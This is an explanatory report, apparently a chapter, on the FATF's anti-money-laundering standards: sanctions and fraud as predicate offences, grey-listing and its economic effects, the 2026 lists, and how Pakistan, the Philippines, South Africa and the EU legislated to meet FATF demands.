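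In October 2021, a few months after the study, the FATF plenary added "several indicative examples" to the definition of environmental crime. The FATF (2021) explained that countries differed more over the meaning of this offence than over other predicate offences. The amendment added little to the existing duty, but it gave governments a clearer idea of what the category covered.

### When breaking sanctions becomes a predicate offence

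Sanctions evasion is not one of the FATF's designated categories, and it has entered money-laundering law differently. Recommendations 6 and 7 require countries to freeze the assets of people on UN lists, but do not require them to treat a trader's profit from breaking sanctions as criminal proceeds.

EU Directive 2024/1226, adopted in April 2024, gave member states until May 2025 to make intentional breaches of EU sanctions a crime. The offences include giving money to a sanctioned person, trading in banned goods and helping someone hide frozen assets. States may leave out breaches worth less than €10,000, except those involving military or dual-use goods, and the directive exempts humanitarian aid. It also extended the EU's money-laundering offence to the proceeds of sanctions violations.

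Suppose a German company sells machine tools for €400,000 to a dealer in Kazakhstan, knowing that he will send them on to Russia in breach of EU sanctions. Neither the company nor the dealer is on a sanctions list, so the bank's name check finds no match. But the sale is now a crime, and the €400,000 is its proceeds. If the bank suspects where the tools are going, it has to file a suspicious transaction report.

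A sale that breaches EU sanctions today might have been legal a year earlier. EU governments impose sanctions by unanimous decision as part of their foreign policy, and when they ban sales of another type of machine, the profits from those sales become criminal proceeds without any new debate about money laundering. An all-crimes rule has a similar effect, but a legislature must first create the offence. With sanctions, ministers can change what banks must watch for in response to a war, and change it back when relations improve.

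There are good reasons for the directive. Member states had punished sanctions breaches very differently, which gave exporters a reason to trade through the most lenient state. Evaders also use the same kinds of shell companies and false invoices as other criminals. GCFFC reports that a single market in criminal services now supports fraud, drug trafficking, sanctions evasion and environmental crime.

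But almost every country treats heroin money as criminal, whereas the €400,000 is criminal in Germany and may be ordinary income in a country that has not joined the sanctions. A bank there may have nothing to report, and the government may refuse to help investigate something its own law allows. The FATF has so far avoided this issue, including in its 2025 study of proliferation financing.

### Fraud in 2026

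Few crimes produce more money than fraud. Of the jurisdictions assessed, 156, or 90%, have identified it as a major laundering risk (FATF, 2026). The FATF (2026) estimates losses of nearly $500 billion for 2024–2025, while The Tribune's *Fraud fight tops FATF agenda as global network meets in Mexico City* reports that Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, cited an estimate of $1 trillion for a single year.

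According to the FATF, ministers promised in their April 2026 declaration to use all existing tools against fraud and to learn more about scam centres and criminals' use of companies, virtual assets and artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom took over the presidency on 1 July, and the new president, Giles Thomson, launched a two-year fraud roadmap the same day. Under the timetable in FinTech Global's *FATF declares war on $500bn global fraud epidemic*, the FATF was to gather evidence until October, focusing particularly on scam compounds, the large sites from which gangs run romance and investment scams. It expects to make recommendations by February 2027 and to work on implementing them until June 2028.

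In fraud, the bank's customer can be the victim rather than the suspect. Suppose a caller claims to be from the bank's security team and persuades the café owner to move €8,000 to a "safe" account. She has proved her identity, the money came from a legal source, and she approved the payment herself. The suspect is whoever controls the receiving account, probably at another bank. Reporting her would achieve nothing, and a report about the recipient may arrive after the money has gone.

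The FATF mostly recommends tools for acting quickly. One is to check that the name the payer enters matches the name on the receiving account before the payment goes through. Another is to suspend suspicious payments, a power that countries should have under the asset-recovery rules the FATF revised in 2023. These measures protect customers in a way that most earlier ones did not, and they are probably easier to defend to the public.

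The UK presidency also wants banks to share more information with one another and with the authorities, including across borders. In Hong Kong and Singapore, bank staff and police already work side by side in anti-scam centres and stop payments before the money leaves, according to GCFFC. GCFFC also says the FATF plans to write such sharing into its standards. Sharing helps to catch accounts that move stolen money between banks, but if one bank wrongly suspects a customer, others could refuse to serve her without her knowing why.

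### Asking less of low-risk customers

The FATF has also tried to make its rules lighter. In February 2021 it started a project on the unintended consequences of its standards. These consequences include financial exclusion and de-risking, in which firms close or refuse whole classes of accounts instead of managing each customer's risk. The FATF's main remedy is the risk-based approach, under which firms match the strength of their checks to the risk.

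In February 2025 the FATF strengthened this approach in Recommendation 1. Countries must now "allow and encourage" firms to use simpler checks where risks are lower, whereas previously they could choose whether to allow them. The FATF (2025) also replaced "commensurate" with "proportionate" throughout the Recommendations and defined the new term, after a consultation that drew more than 140 responses. In June it updated its non-binding guidance on financial inclusion, which collects examples from different countries (Regulation Tomorrow, *FATF updates guidance paper on anti-money laundering and terrorist financing measures*, 2025). Supervisors began to pass on the February changes, as in the British Virgin Islands Financial Services Commission's slides, *Revisions to Recommendation 1* (2025).

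Suppose a seasonal farm worker with no proof of address wants an account that can hold at most €300. Her bank might accept a letter from her employer and review the account less often than it would review a company's account. A country that forbids all such arrangements would now break the standard.

This changes the Recommendations, so it has more formal force than any list of warning signs. But it only requires countries to permit simpler checks, and a bank can still refuse to use them. A bank that accepts the letter may have to justify that decision to its supervisor if the worker turns out to be moving money for a gang, while a bank that turns her away loses a customer who would have earned it almost nothing. Unless supervisors tolerate some honest mistakes, many banks will probably keep asking for proof of address.

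Recommendation 1 can also add to a bank's work, because firms assessing their risks must consider each new crime that the FATF studies. In its programme, the UK presidency promises more action on fraud but also, according to the FATF, wants authorities and firms to "reduce activity where risks are lower". That reduction would be easier if firms knew which checks prevent crime. GCFFC puts the cost of compliance at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, compared with small recorded confiscations, and says that the preventive effect "goes unmeasured".

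## How grey-listing spreads the rules

A government that ignores the FATF's standards breaks no treaty, but it risks being named on a public list of countries that fall short. Banks around the world check that list when they decide whom to do business with. The FATF has used two such lists and dropped the first, partly because other institutions thought it unfair.

### The first blacklist, 2000 to 2006

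In February 2000 the FATF published 25 criteria for deciding whether a country was obstructing efforts against money laundering. Most concerned familiar problems such as anonymous accounts, strict bank secrecy and companies with hidden owners. One covered countries that refused to help foreign courts because a case involved tax, although the FATF did not yet require its own members to treat tax evasion as a predicate offence for money laundering.

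The FATF examined 47 countries and territories over the next two years and put 23 of them on a list of "non-cooperative countries and territories". It listed 15 in June 2000, including the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Israel, Liechtenstein, Panama and Russia, and eight more in 2001. It told banks to pay special attention to business with these places, and called for tougher countermeasures against Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar. Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, had licensed some 400 offshore banks.

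The list got results quickly. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama changed their laws and came off it within a year. The FATF removed the last country, Myanmar, in October 2006.

But the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank disliked the method. They assess countries' financial systems with the government's consent and try to apply the same standards to everyone. The FATF had examined only non-members, without their consent, against criteria they had no part in writing. Its own members, which included Switzerland and Luxembourg, reviewed one another under a separate procedure. In 2002 the IMF and the World Bank agreed to test assessments of laundering controls on condition that the FATF would not start another round of listing during the trial.

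In 2009, after the financial crisis, the G20 asked the FATF to revive its reviews of countries with weak controls, and the FATF began listing countries again. The new lists, first published in February 2010, could include FATF members, which answered one of the objections to the old lists. Greece and Türkiye were on the first grey list. Iceland was added in 2019, Türkiye again in 2021 and South Africa in 2023.

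### Getting on the list and off it

Most countries reach the grey list through a poor mutual evaluation. (A country can also come under review if it refuses to take part in evaluations, or if a member raises a specific risk.) The process then runs as follows:

1. The country fails by enough to trigger a review. In the round of evaluations behind the present list, it was enough to be partially compliant or non-compliant on 20 of the 40 Recommendations, or to have low effectiveness in six of the 11 areas that assessors rate. Failing three of six basic Recommendations also counted. Those six include the laundering and terrorist financing offences, customer checks and suspicious transaction reports.
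2. The country has an observation period, normally a year, in which to fix the problems. A committee of officials, the International Co-operation Review Group, then looks at what remains.
3. If too much remains, the FATF draws up an action plan with deadlines, and the government commits itself to the plan at a high political level.
4. The FATF adds the country to the grey list at one of its three plenaries a year.
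5. The government reports its progress until the plenary decides that it has "substantially completed" the plan.
6. Assessors visit to check that the reforms are working and that the government still supports them.
7. If the visit goes well, the plenary removes the country.

Bosnia and Herzegovina went on the grey list 18 months after its December 2024 evaluation. Algeria committed to an action plan in October 2024. The plenary judged that plan substantially complete in February 2026, according to the FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), and Algeria came off the list in June.

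The action plans show how grey-listing extends each of the FATF's newer purposes to countries that had no say in adopting them. The FATF's *grey list* (2026), issued in June, sets out what each government still has to do. Laos has to supervise how banks apply the freezes on proliferation financing. Bosnia has to clarify its terrorist financing offence. Monaco, which charges most of its residents no income tax, had to improve its understanding of money laundering linked to "income tax fraud committed abroad", a subject the FATF's founders had left out.

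Some countries cannot complete the process for leaving the grey list. All of Cameroon's and Haiti's deadlines have expired, although the FATF recognises that Haiti's government is working during a security crisis. Syria and Yemen have been on the list since 2010. The FATF accepted in 2014 that both had addressed their action plans on paper, but they stayed on the list because war prevented it from sending assessors to confirm this.

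In October 2024 the FATF changed how it chooses which poor performers to review, after years of complaints that the grey list consisted mainly of poor countries. It now gives priority to its own members, nearly all high-income countries and countries whose financial sectors hold more than $10 billion. Countries that the UN classes as least developed are exempt unless the FATF finds that they pose a significant risk, and then they have two years to improve instead of one. The new criteria apply to the current round of evaluations. The countries now on the list were added under the old criteria, so it will take a few years to see whether the change makes much difference.

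### What a listing does to a payment

Formally, a grey-listing requires very little of banks. The FATF "does not call for the application of enhanced due diligence measures" (extra checks on customers from the listed country), and it opposes de-risking, in which banks cut off whole classes of customers. It only encourages governments to consider its findings when they assess risk.

Suppose the café owner buys coffee from an exporter in Kenya and pays in dollars. Kenya has been on the grey list since February 2024. The money passes through an American correspondent bank where the exporter's Kenyan bank has an account. The American bank doesn't know the exporter, but its supervisor can punish it if criminal money comes through that account. After the listing, the American bank may ask the Kenyan bank for more documents and charge it more. If the account earns little, closing it may be the cheapest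 option. Every customer of the Kenyan bank, even those who have done nothing wrong, would then have to find another way to receive dollars.

National authorities add to this pressure, mostly in mild language. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reproduces a notice in which FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, tells American firms to consider the FATF's position when they review their risk policies. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions* (2026) encourages firms to weigh the risks of grey-listed countries even though the FATF asks for no extra checks. A cautious compliance officer will probably treat both as a warning. *FACT Sheets*, from the American campaign group FACT Coalition, describes the big banks as "unofficial market enforcers of FATF findings".

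Under EU law, the European Commission has to identify high-risk countries outside the EU, as it explains in *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level*, and EU banks have to apply enhanced checks to business with them. The Commission keeps its own list but generally follows the FATF's, with a delay. The FATF doesn't ask for enhanced checks when it grey-lists a country, but the listing therefore usually leads to compulsory ones in the 27 EU countries. The delay also means that countries that have reformed can stay on the EU's list after the FATF removes them from its own. The FATF removed Monaco on 30 October 2026, but Monaco stays on the EU's list until the Commission formally decides to take it off, according to Brodie (2026), *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*.

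Britain used to require automatic checks for countries on either FATF list. Since 30 June 2026 it has required them only for countries on the black list, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026), though a bank must still check more closely any customer it judges to be high-risk. If payments between Britain and grey-listed countries now recover while payments between the EU and those countries do not, that would be good evidence that the legal duty matters more than the FATF's announcement.

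Lenders can make leaving the grey list a condition of their loans. Pakistan, which was on the list from 2018 to 2022, borrowed from the IMF in 2019 and promised as part of the programme to strengthen its controls so that it could leave the list. The loan helped to enforce the grey list, although the IMF had objected to the FATF's first list.

### Does it cost countries money?

The most quoted estimate comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 IMF working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold. They studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and used a machine-learning method to choose which other influences on investment to control for. Capital inflows were lower by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was on the grey list. In separate estimates, direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9%, and other flows, such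 as bank loans, by 3.6%.

In an economy of $100 billion, this effect would mean $7.6 billion less foreign money, which is more than many such economies attract in a normal year. A fall that large is possible because inflows can turn negative when foreigners withdraw what they had invested, but it would be rash to apply the figure to any particular country. The main difficulty is that the FATF lists countries with weak courts and poor supervision, and investors may be leaving for the same reasons. Statistical controls can account only for the weaknesses that researchers have measured.

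The effect looks smaller in payments data. In a 2016 paper for the Center for Global Development, Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki examined messages on SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions. They found that countries on the FATF's lists received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. This fits the story of the Kenyan exporter, since foreign banks became more reluctant to send money into listed countries but had no influence over customers there sending money out.

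Other researchers have found little effect. Anna Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro studied bank flows in 126 countries between 1996 and 2014 and found no general stigma from listing. In 2009, Robert Kudrle found no substantial or consistent change in banking business after international bodies blacklisted tax havens around 2000.

Several differences between the studies probably account for much of the disagreement:

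- Kida and Paetzold left out rich countries. A tax haven may have customers who value its secrecy and stay when it appears on a list, or even come because of it. An emerging economy that needs foreign loans has no such customers to offset the ones it loses.
- The older lists came at a time when banks faced smaller fines for lapses. American authorities imposed penalties of a billion dollars or more on several banks after 2010, which gave correspondent banks a much better reason to avoid doubtful business.
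- The studies measure different things. Payments can fall in number while their total value holds up, if banks drop small customers and keep large ones.
- Investors can read a bad evaluation more than a year before the listing. A study that compares the months just before and after the announcement will miss whatever they did in the meantime.

The evidence that listing countries changes their laws is better. The political scientist Julia Morse studied the lists published since 2010 in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). Listed countries were quicker to pass laws that met the FATF's standard on terrorist financing, and the pressure worked best on countries that depended on international markets. Morse credits banks and investors with most of the enforcement, since the FATF cannot fine anyone.

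Jason Sharman puts more weight on reputation, arguing in *The Bark Is the Bite* (2009) that naming a country harms it even if no formal sanctions follow. A financial centre depends on trust, and a bank may avoid a listed centre just because it expects its own partners to object.

Together, Morse's and Sharman's accounts explain why the uncertainty over capital flows may not matter much to governments. A finance minister who has read that listing costs 7.6% of GDP has a strong reason to rush a bill through parliament, whether or not the figure is right for her country. But a new law is only the first thing the FATF asks for, and neither Morse's results nor the capital-flow studies show that laundering falls afterwards. Sharman doubts that it does, arguing in *The Money Laundry* (2011) that poor countries adopted expensive anti-laundering rules mainly because of outside pressure and got little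 protection from crime in return.

### The lists at the end of 2026

| Plenary in 2026 | Added to the grey list | Removed | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Kuwait, Papua New Guinea | None | 22 |
| June | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq | Algeria, Namibia | 22 |
| October | None | Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Monaco | 18 |

The 18 that remain are Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, the British Virgin Islands and Yemen.

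Vietnam is in the most trouble. On 26 June 2026, its government adopted a national plan to carry out its commitments, according to *Le Vietnam adopte un plan d'action contre le blanchiment d'argent* (Le Courrier du Vietnam, 2026). Four months later, the FATF expressed "significant concern" at the pace of reform. The FATF will consider next steps if it sees no tangible improvement by its next plenary, due in February 2027, according to *International cooperation*, a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, Finanssivalvonta. The FATF did not name those steps, but the obvious threat is the black list, where it moved Myanmar in October 2022 after that country missed its own deadlines.

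Only three countries are on the black list, and the FATF asks for different treatment of each. For North Korea, Finanssivalvonta lists three countermeasures: ending correspondent relationships with its banks, closing their foreign branches and limiting business with its people. For Iran, the FATF wants countermeasures such as keeping Iranian banks from opening branches abroad. For Myanmar, it asks only for enhanced checks and warns banks not to disrupt humanitarian aid or the money migrants send home.

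The FATF's demands can extend even to the terms on which a country joins a treaty. Iran has joined the UN conventions on organised crime and terrorist financing, but with reservations that the FATF considers too broad. The FATF wants Iran to remove any exception from its terrorist financing offence, including by changing primary legislation. Treaty law leaves it to other states to object to a reservation, but in this case the FATF, which has no treaty of its own, decides whether the reservation is acceptable and asks banks to act on its judgment.

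### Are the lists politically biased?

Governments on the grey list often say that politics put them there. Russia is an awkward test of that claim, because both its supporters and its opponents can use its case to argue that the FATF is biased.

Russia was on the first blacklist in 2000, came off in 2002 and joined the FATF in 2003. The FATF suspended its membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, and confirmed in June 2026 that the suspension stands. Russia can no longer take part in FATF meetings, but it still has to meet the standards and remains in the regional body for Eurasia. The FATF acted because of the war, not because of how Russian banks check their customers, which supports the complaint that membership depends on politics.

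Yet the FATF has put Russia on neither list, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. The United States has accused Russia's central bank of organising secret accounts for North Korean banks, a more serious matter than most of the items in Kenya's action plan. The ordinary criteria gave little basis for listing Russia, because its last evaluation, in 2019, was fairly favourable. The FATF could have acted on a specific risk instead, but China and India would probably not have agreed. The suspension affects Russia's participation in the FATF, but it is not an instruction to banks in other countries to check Russian payments more closely.

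The mix of countries on the list also gives some support to the charge of bias. None of the 18 is itself a member of the FATF (Kuwait belongs only through the Gulf Co-operation Council), and only Kuwait and the British Virgin Islands are clearly rich. No G7 country has ever been listed. But the list has included other small rich financial centres. Monaco has just spent more than two years on it, and Malta and the United Arab Emirates were on it earlier in the decade.

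Poor countries would probably do badly under any fair test, because investigating a laundering case takes trained police, working courts and good records. The more serious problem is that assessors rate how well a country's system works, with little regard to how much of the world's criminal money passes through it. One bad gap in a country with enormous banks and millions of companies can matter far more to a drug cartel than South Sudan failing in nearly every area.

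The United States has such a gap, because in most of the country people could long set up a company without telling any authority who really owned it. For their book *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of company-formation firms in more than 180 countries. Firms in tax havens asked for proof of identity more often than firms in rich countries, and American firms were among the laxest. By then, some of the small islands the FATF had blacklisted in 2000 were following its rules better than the United States was.

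Congress responded with a law that made many companies report their owners to the Treasury from 2024. The FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the American rating on company ownership from non-compliant to largely compliant. But in March 2025 FinCEN exempted domestic companies, so only foreign companies registered to do business in the country still had to report, according to *Corporate Transparency* (2026) by the GAO, Congress's audit office. A final rule in August 2026 made the exemption permanent, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

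FATF assessors had visited the United States in March 2026, between the exemption and the final rule, with colleagues from the Asia/Pacific and Caribbean regional bodies. In their report, published around the beginning of December, the three organisations concluded that the country was falling short against money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing, according to Appel's *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (2026). PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) names two main weaknesses, in corporate transparency and in the regulation of professionals outside finance.

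The FATF rated the United States "low" on company ownership, the worst of four grades, and placed it in enhanced follow-up, according to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026). Assessors had given the country the same grade on this subject in 2016. Pycraft also points to a separate request that would let the government dispose of ownership reports that companies have already filed.

Enhanced follow-up means closer reporting to the plenary, and many countries go through it without nearing the grey list. A low grade in one area is far from enough to start a listing review. In 2024 the United States had failing marks on eight Recommendations, compared with the 20 that could trigger a review in the last round. So the FATF has not obviously bent its criteria to spare the Americans, and it deserves credit for publicly criticising them on their weakest point.

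Money Laundering Bulletin's *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* asks whether the country would ever be grey-listed even if it deserved to be. That seems very unlikely. Members would have to agree to list a founder that supplies much of the FATF's influence, and the listing might not work if they did. Kenya's banks suffer when American correspondent banks become wary of them, but few banks could be as wary of the United States, because they need access to dollars.

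## How non-binding recommendations become national law

A bank does not have to follow a FATF Recommendation until a national law or regulation requires it to. Governments therefore take bills to their parliaments, often with a FATF deadline approaching and grey-listing as the penalty for missing it. Pakistan, the Philippines and South Africa passed such laws between 2020 and 2022, and legislators in all three countries changed parts of them.

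### From the plenary to the statute

Tax crime in the Philippines shows the usual route.

| Stage | Who decides | What it meant for tax crime |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | FATF plenary | Laundering law should cover all serious offences |
| Interpretive note and glossary | FATF plenary | Serious offences include tax crimes, but countries can define them |
| Assessment methodology | FATF plenary | Assessors check that the country's law covers each category of offence |
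| Rating | Assessors, then a plenary of the FATF or a regional body | A gap in the law can lower the country's grade |
| Bill | National parliament | The Philippine Congress chose which tax offences to include, and above what amount |

The methodology is essentially a checklist. Assessors use it partly to check technical compliance, meaning whether the required laws exist, according to the FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance*. They give the country one of four grades on each Recommendation. In 2021 South Africa was compliant with three, largely compliant with 17, partially compliant with 15 and non-compliant with five. The last two grades count as failures, so its government had 20 failures to fix.

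Parliaments have no formal role before a bill reaches them, though they can question ministers about what their officials are agreeing to. Under the 2012 mandate, reproduced by Oxford Public International Law, member governments commit to "endorse and implement" the Recommendations, and so promise laws that their parliaments have not yet seen. A parliament can amend, delay or reject the bill. But assessors then judge whether the finished law is good enough, so legislators who soften a bill have to guess how much the assessors will accept.

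### The Philippines: four days of debate and a president's conditions

The FATF put the Philippines on its first blacklist in 2000, and the country's Congress passed an Anti-Money Laundering Act the following year. The FATF later wanted changes to that act by October 2020, but moved the deadline to 1 February 2021 because of the pandemic.

The Philippine House of Representatives passed its bill to strengthen the Anti-Money Laundering Act on 1 December 2020. The Senate's version reached the floor on 9 December, and senators debated it on four days that month (Senate of the Philippines, *Strengthening the Anti-Money Laundering Act*, 2020). On 15 December President Rodrigo Duterte certified the bill as urgent, which would have let the Senate skip the usual three-day wait before its final vote. But he made the certification conditional on a lower threshold for tax crimes, an unchanged reporting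 threshold for property deals and more investigative powers for the Anti-Money Laundering Council, the country's financial intelligence unit.

Senators objected that the president was telling them what to pass. Rappler's *Senate rejects Duterte move* reports that even the Senate president, Vicente Sotto, a political ally of Duterte, said the conditions violated the separation of powers. The Senate ignored the certification, so it had to delay the final vote until after the Christmas recess. It passed the bill 21 to 0 on 18 January. Negotiators from the two houses agreed on a common text the next day, and Duterte signed it on 29 January, three days before the deadline.

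Legislators changed three things that people outside Congress cared about:

- **Tax.** The Senate's banks committee had proposed counting only tax crimes above 50 million pesos. The Senate cut this to 25 million, about $520,000, as Manila Bulletin's *Senate OKs bill adding teeth to AMLA* (2020) reports. The House and Duterte wanted 20 million, but the Senate's figure survived. The negotiators also limited the offence to tax evasion under one section of the tax code.
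- **Property.** An early proposal would have made brokers and developers report deals above 1 million pesos. The industry protested, both houses raised the figure to 5 million, and the final law applies only to single cash transactions above 7.5 million.
- **Subpoenas.** The council wanted to summon people and documents itself, with punishment for anyone who refused. Senator Franklin Drilon warned of abuse, according to Manila Bulletin's *Senators wary of additional powers sought by AMLC* (2020). Under the final law, the council has to apply to a court for subpoenas and search warrants.

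The council's head, Mel Georgie Racela, was satisfied. In *Bicameral panel approves stricter 'dirty money' rules*, Tadalan quotes him as saying that the tax threshold "should not be a deal breaker", because the FATF asked only for serious tax crimes and Congress could decide which were serious. The president's figure of 20 million was therefore a domestic preference, although he had called it essential to the bill's objectives.

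The law also included many less contested provisions, such as those on online casinos serving foreigners and asset freezes for proliferation financing. When Senator Ralph Recto asked what compliance would cost the banks, the bill's sponsor, Grace Poe, had no figure, according to the Senate of the Philippines' *Expanded AMLA's effects on doing business* (2020). In her closing speech (*Transcript of Sen. Grace Poe's Speech*, 2021), Poe described a conflict between following an international body's advice and keeping the country's laws free of its influence, but she thought Congress had found a middle course.

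The FATF put the Philippines on the grey list that June anyway. Congress had met the deadline for the law, but the government still had to show results, and the country stayed on the list until February 2025.

### Pakistan: amendments in August, a walkout in September

Pakistan was on the grey list and had a 27-point action plan when its parliament amended ten acts through 13 bills between February and September 2020, according to *Pakistan clears FATF legal hurdles* (Shehzad, 2020). Prime Minister Imran Khan's coalition controlled the National Assembly, but the opposition had a majority in the Senate. When the Senate rejects a bill, the government can put it to a joint sitting of both houses.

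The opposition got much of what it wanted that summer. Former prime minister Shahid Khaqan Abbasi says in Pakistan Today's *FATF-related bills sail smoothly through Senate* (2020) that the government accepted changes to two bills in late July, including a change to the definition of "person" in an anti-terrorism bill. A third bill, on helping other countries with criminal cases, had passed the Assembly in January, but the government had kept it from the Senate because it expected to lose. Its original text gave the interior ministry's top official power to seek details of any citizen's foreign bank accounts, and the opposition feared that the government could hand citizens over to countries with which Pakistan had no treaty.

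After two days of talks, the government accepted more than two dozen opposition amendments, and a joint sitting passed the bill on 6 August. One amendment gave the official's powers to a committee that included officials from other ministries and the provinces. Dawn reported that Bilawal Bhutto-Zardari, who led one of the two main opposition parties, claimed to have stopped a "black law" presented as a FATF condition. Smaller religious and nationalist parties still opposed the bill, and later that month they accused the government of rushing legislation under international pressure.

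Cooperation then broke down. On 25 August the Senate rejected two more bills after the government's leader in the chamber refused to apologise for remarks about opposition politicians, as Dawn's *Opposition-ruled Senate rejects two FATF bills* (2020) reports. One bill was on money laundering and the other was on waqf properties (Islamic charitable endowments) in the capital. On the morning of 16 September the Senate also rejected an anti-terrorism bill by 34 votes to 31, one day after the Assembly passed it.

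The government took all three bills to a joint sitting the same day. The waqf bill passed by 200 votes to 190, even though the government had fewer members than the opposition across the two houses, according to Anadolu Agency's *Pakistan parliament passes anti-money laundering bills* (2020). The house voted down the opposition's amendments, and the speaker allowed only members proposing amendments to speak. The opposition walked out, and the other two bills then passed with no votes against. One of these let investigators run undercover operations, intercept communications and access computers in terrorist-financing cases, with a court's permission. Members also passed five bills unrelated to the FATF, on subjects such as map-making, medical regulation and disability rights.

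The opposition had mixed motives. It objected to warrantless arrests for money laundering, and an opposition member quoted in Pakistan Today's *NA approves two FATF-related bills amid opp's ruckus* (2020) refused to accept 90 days' detention "under the pretext of economic terrorism". But Khan complained that the opposition had also demanded 34 changes to the rules of the National Accountability Bureau, the anti-corruption agency, which was pursuing several opposition leaders. Both sides may have been using the FATF deadline to pursue other aims.

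The government made concessions when it thought it needed opposition votes and stopped when it found it could win without them. The FATF's requirements did not change between August and September.

### South Africa: five acts in one bill

The FATF published its evaluation of South Africa in October 2021. Officials then spent ten months preparing a bill to change the laws on trusts, non-profit organisations, companies, financial regulation and the Financial Intelligence Centre. The government sent the bill to parliament on 29 August 2022, hoping to keep the country off the grey list the following February. Parliament had less than four months to pass it.

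The National Assembly's finance committee accepted comments on the bill from 27 September to 10 October. The next day, each organisation had ten minutes to speak. Cabinet had let the National Treasury skip the usual study of social and economic effects. In November the committee refused to go through the bill clause by clause, because the Treasury's input had arrived only that day, according to Moonstone's *MPs decline to process omnibus anti-grey-listing bill*. The Assembly passed the bill on 22 November, the upper house passed it on 13 December, and the president signed it on 22 December.

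Much of the argument was about non-profits. The original bill would have made every non-profit register with the Department of Social Development, which already had a backlog of 6,041 applications. After protests, the Treasury limited the duty to organisations that send donations abroad or provide certain services there. According to the Select Committee on Finance (2022), which handled the bill in the upper house, other changes replaced criminal charges with administrative sanctions for breaches of certain duties, allowed officials to refuse registration only if an organisation failed to meet the requirements, and removed the minister's proposed power to add requirements. In Daily Maverick's *General Laws Amendment Act represents a ‘battle won’ for NPO sector*, the non-profit lawyer Nicole Copley calls the narrower duty a major victory, though others saw no good reason for it.

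Freedom of Religion South Africa, a campaign group, cited the FATF's own interpretive note on non-profits in opposing the bill. A footnote to the note says that organisations already registered with and monitored by tax authorities don't need separate registration to counter terrorist financing. The Treasury replied that the tax service mostly did not check what these organisations spent abroad, and kept the registration requirement.

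Critics failed to toughen the parts of the bill they thought too weak. Trade unions and journalists wanted the public to see who really owned companies. The FATF lets countries decide whether to allow this, and the Treasury left the decision to later regulations.

Participants disagree about whether the process was fair. Caroline James of amaBhungane, an investigative journalism group, wrote in Daily Maverick's *Rushed legislation to strengthen financial oversight and avoid greylisting* (2022) that the haste kept many organisations from making proper submissions. The upper-house committee criticised the Treasury for bringing the bill so late, but said that most of the Assembly committee's changes had come from civil society. Both accounts can be true, since the groups that were heard had some success and others may not have had time to make submissions.

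In *General Laws Amendment Bill debate*, South Africa's finance minister, Godongwana, called the legal changes "one half of the exam we must pass". The government sent its progress report to the FATF's reviewers on 28 November, before the upper house had voted. The FATF still grey-listed South Africa in February 2023 because the country had not yet shown that the system worked, which was the other half of the exam. South Africa came off the list in October 2025.

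### Two rounds of legislation in the European Union

EU countries have an extra stage between the FATF's recommendations and national law. The European Commission, a FATF member, proposes a directive, and the European Parliament and the member governments negotiate the text. National parliaments must then pass laws that achieve what the directive requires. The EU adopted its first anti-money-laundering directive in 1991, a year after the FATF issued its first Recommendations.

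FATF standards become compulsory for EU member states when the EU puts them into a directive. Poland is not a FATF member, but it must still carry out these directives. A country that is late in writing a directive into national law can be taken to court and fined. In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Romania to pay €3 million and Ireland €2 million for being late with the 2015 directive.

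European legislators can also go further than the FATF. In 2018 they gave the public access to registers of companies' real owners. The Court of Justice struck down this public access in November 2022 because it interfered too much with privacy. From July 2027 an EU regulation will set many of the duties on banks. It applies directly, so national parliaments will lose much of the discretion that directives gave them.

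### The charge of policy laundering

Critics accuse a government of policy laundering when it gets an international body to adopt a measure it could not pass at home, then presents the measure to its parliament as an international obligation. In 2005 the American Civil Liberties Union, Privacy International and Statewatch, three civil liberties groups, started a project under that name.

This would be hard to prove of the FATF, because outsiders seldom learn which government proposed what. The charge also doesn't fit Pakistan or the Philippines very well, since neither is a member and so couldn't have used a seat there to write the rules.

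A looser version fits better, in which a government adds measures it already wanted to a bill the FATF has made urgent. After non-profits resisted, South Africa's government had withdrawn an earlier plan to make them register. The Treasury then put registration of all non-profits into the 2022 bill, although the FATF's footnote did not support going that far. Critics say much the same of Türkiye's Law 7262, which combined new controls on associations with measures against weapons proliferation.

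Defenders of the system reply that ministers are accountable. Godongwana had to defend the bill in the Assembly, and the FATF answers to its members' ministers. However, De Vido's commentary for Oxford Public International Law describes such informal bodies as effective but "lacking transparency and accountability". The defenders' reply is weaker still for countries outside the FATF, because a Pakistani minister can answer for a bill but had no vote on the standard it implements.

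They also point out that countries choose their own means, and the evidence for this is stronger. The Philippine Congress set a tax threshold well above Switzerland's, and South Africa greatly narrowed its register. Parliaments can also delay bills, although the delays in Pakistan and the Philippines lasted only weeks and ended before the FATF's deadlines. Legislators mostly won safeguards, higher thresholds and narrower duties. None of the three parliaments seems to have refused outright to legislate on a subject the FATF had raised.

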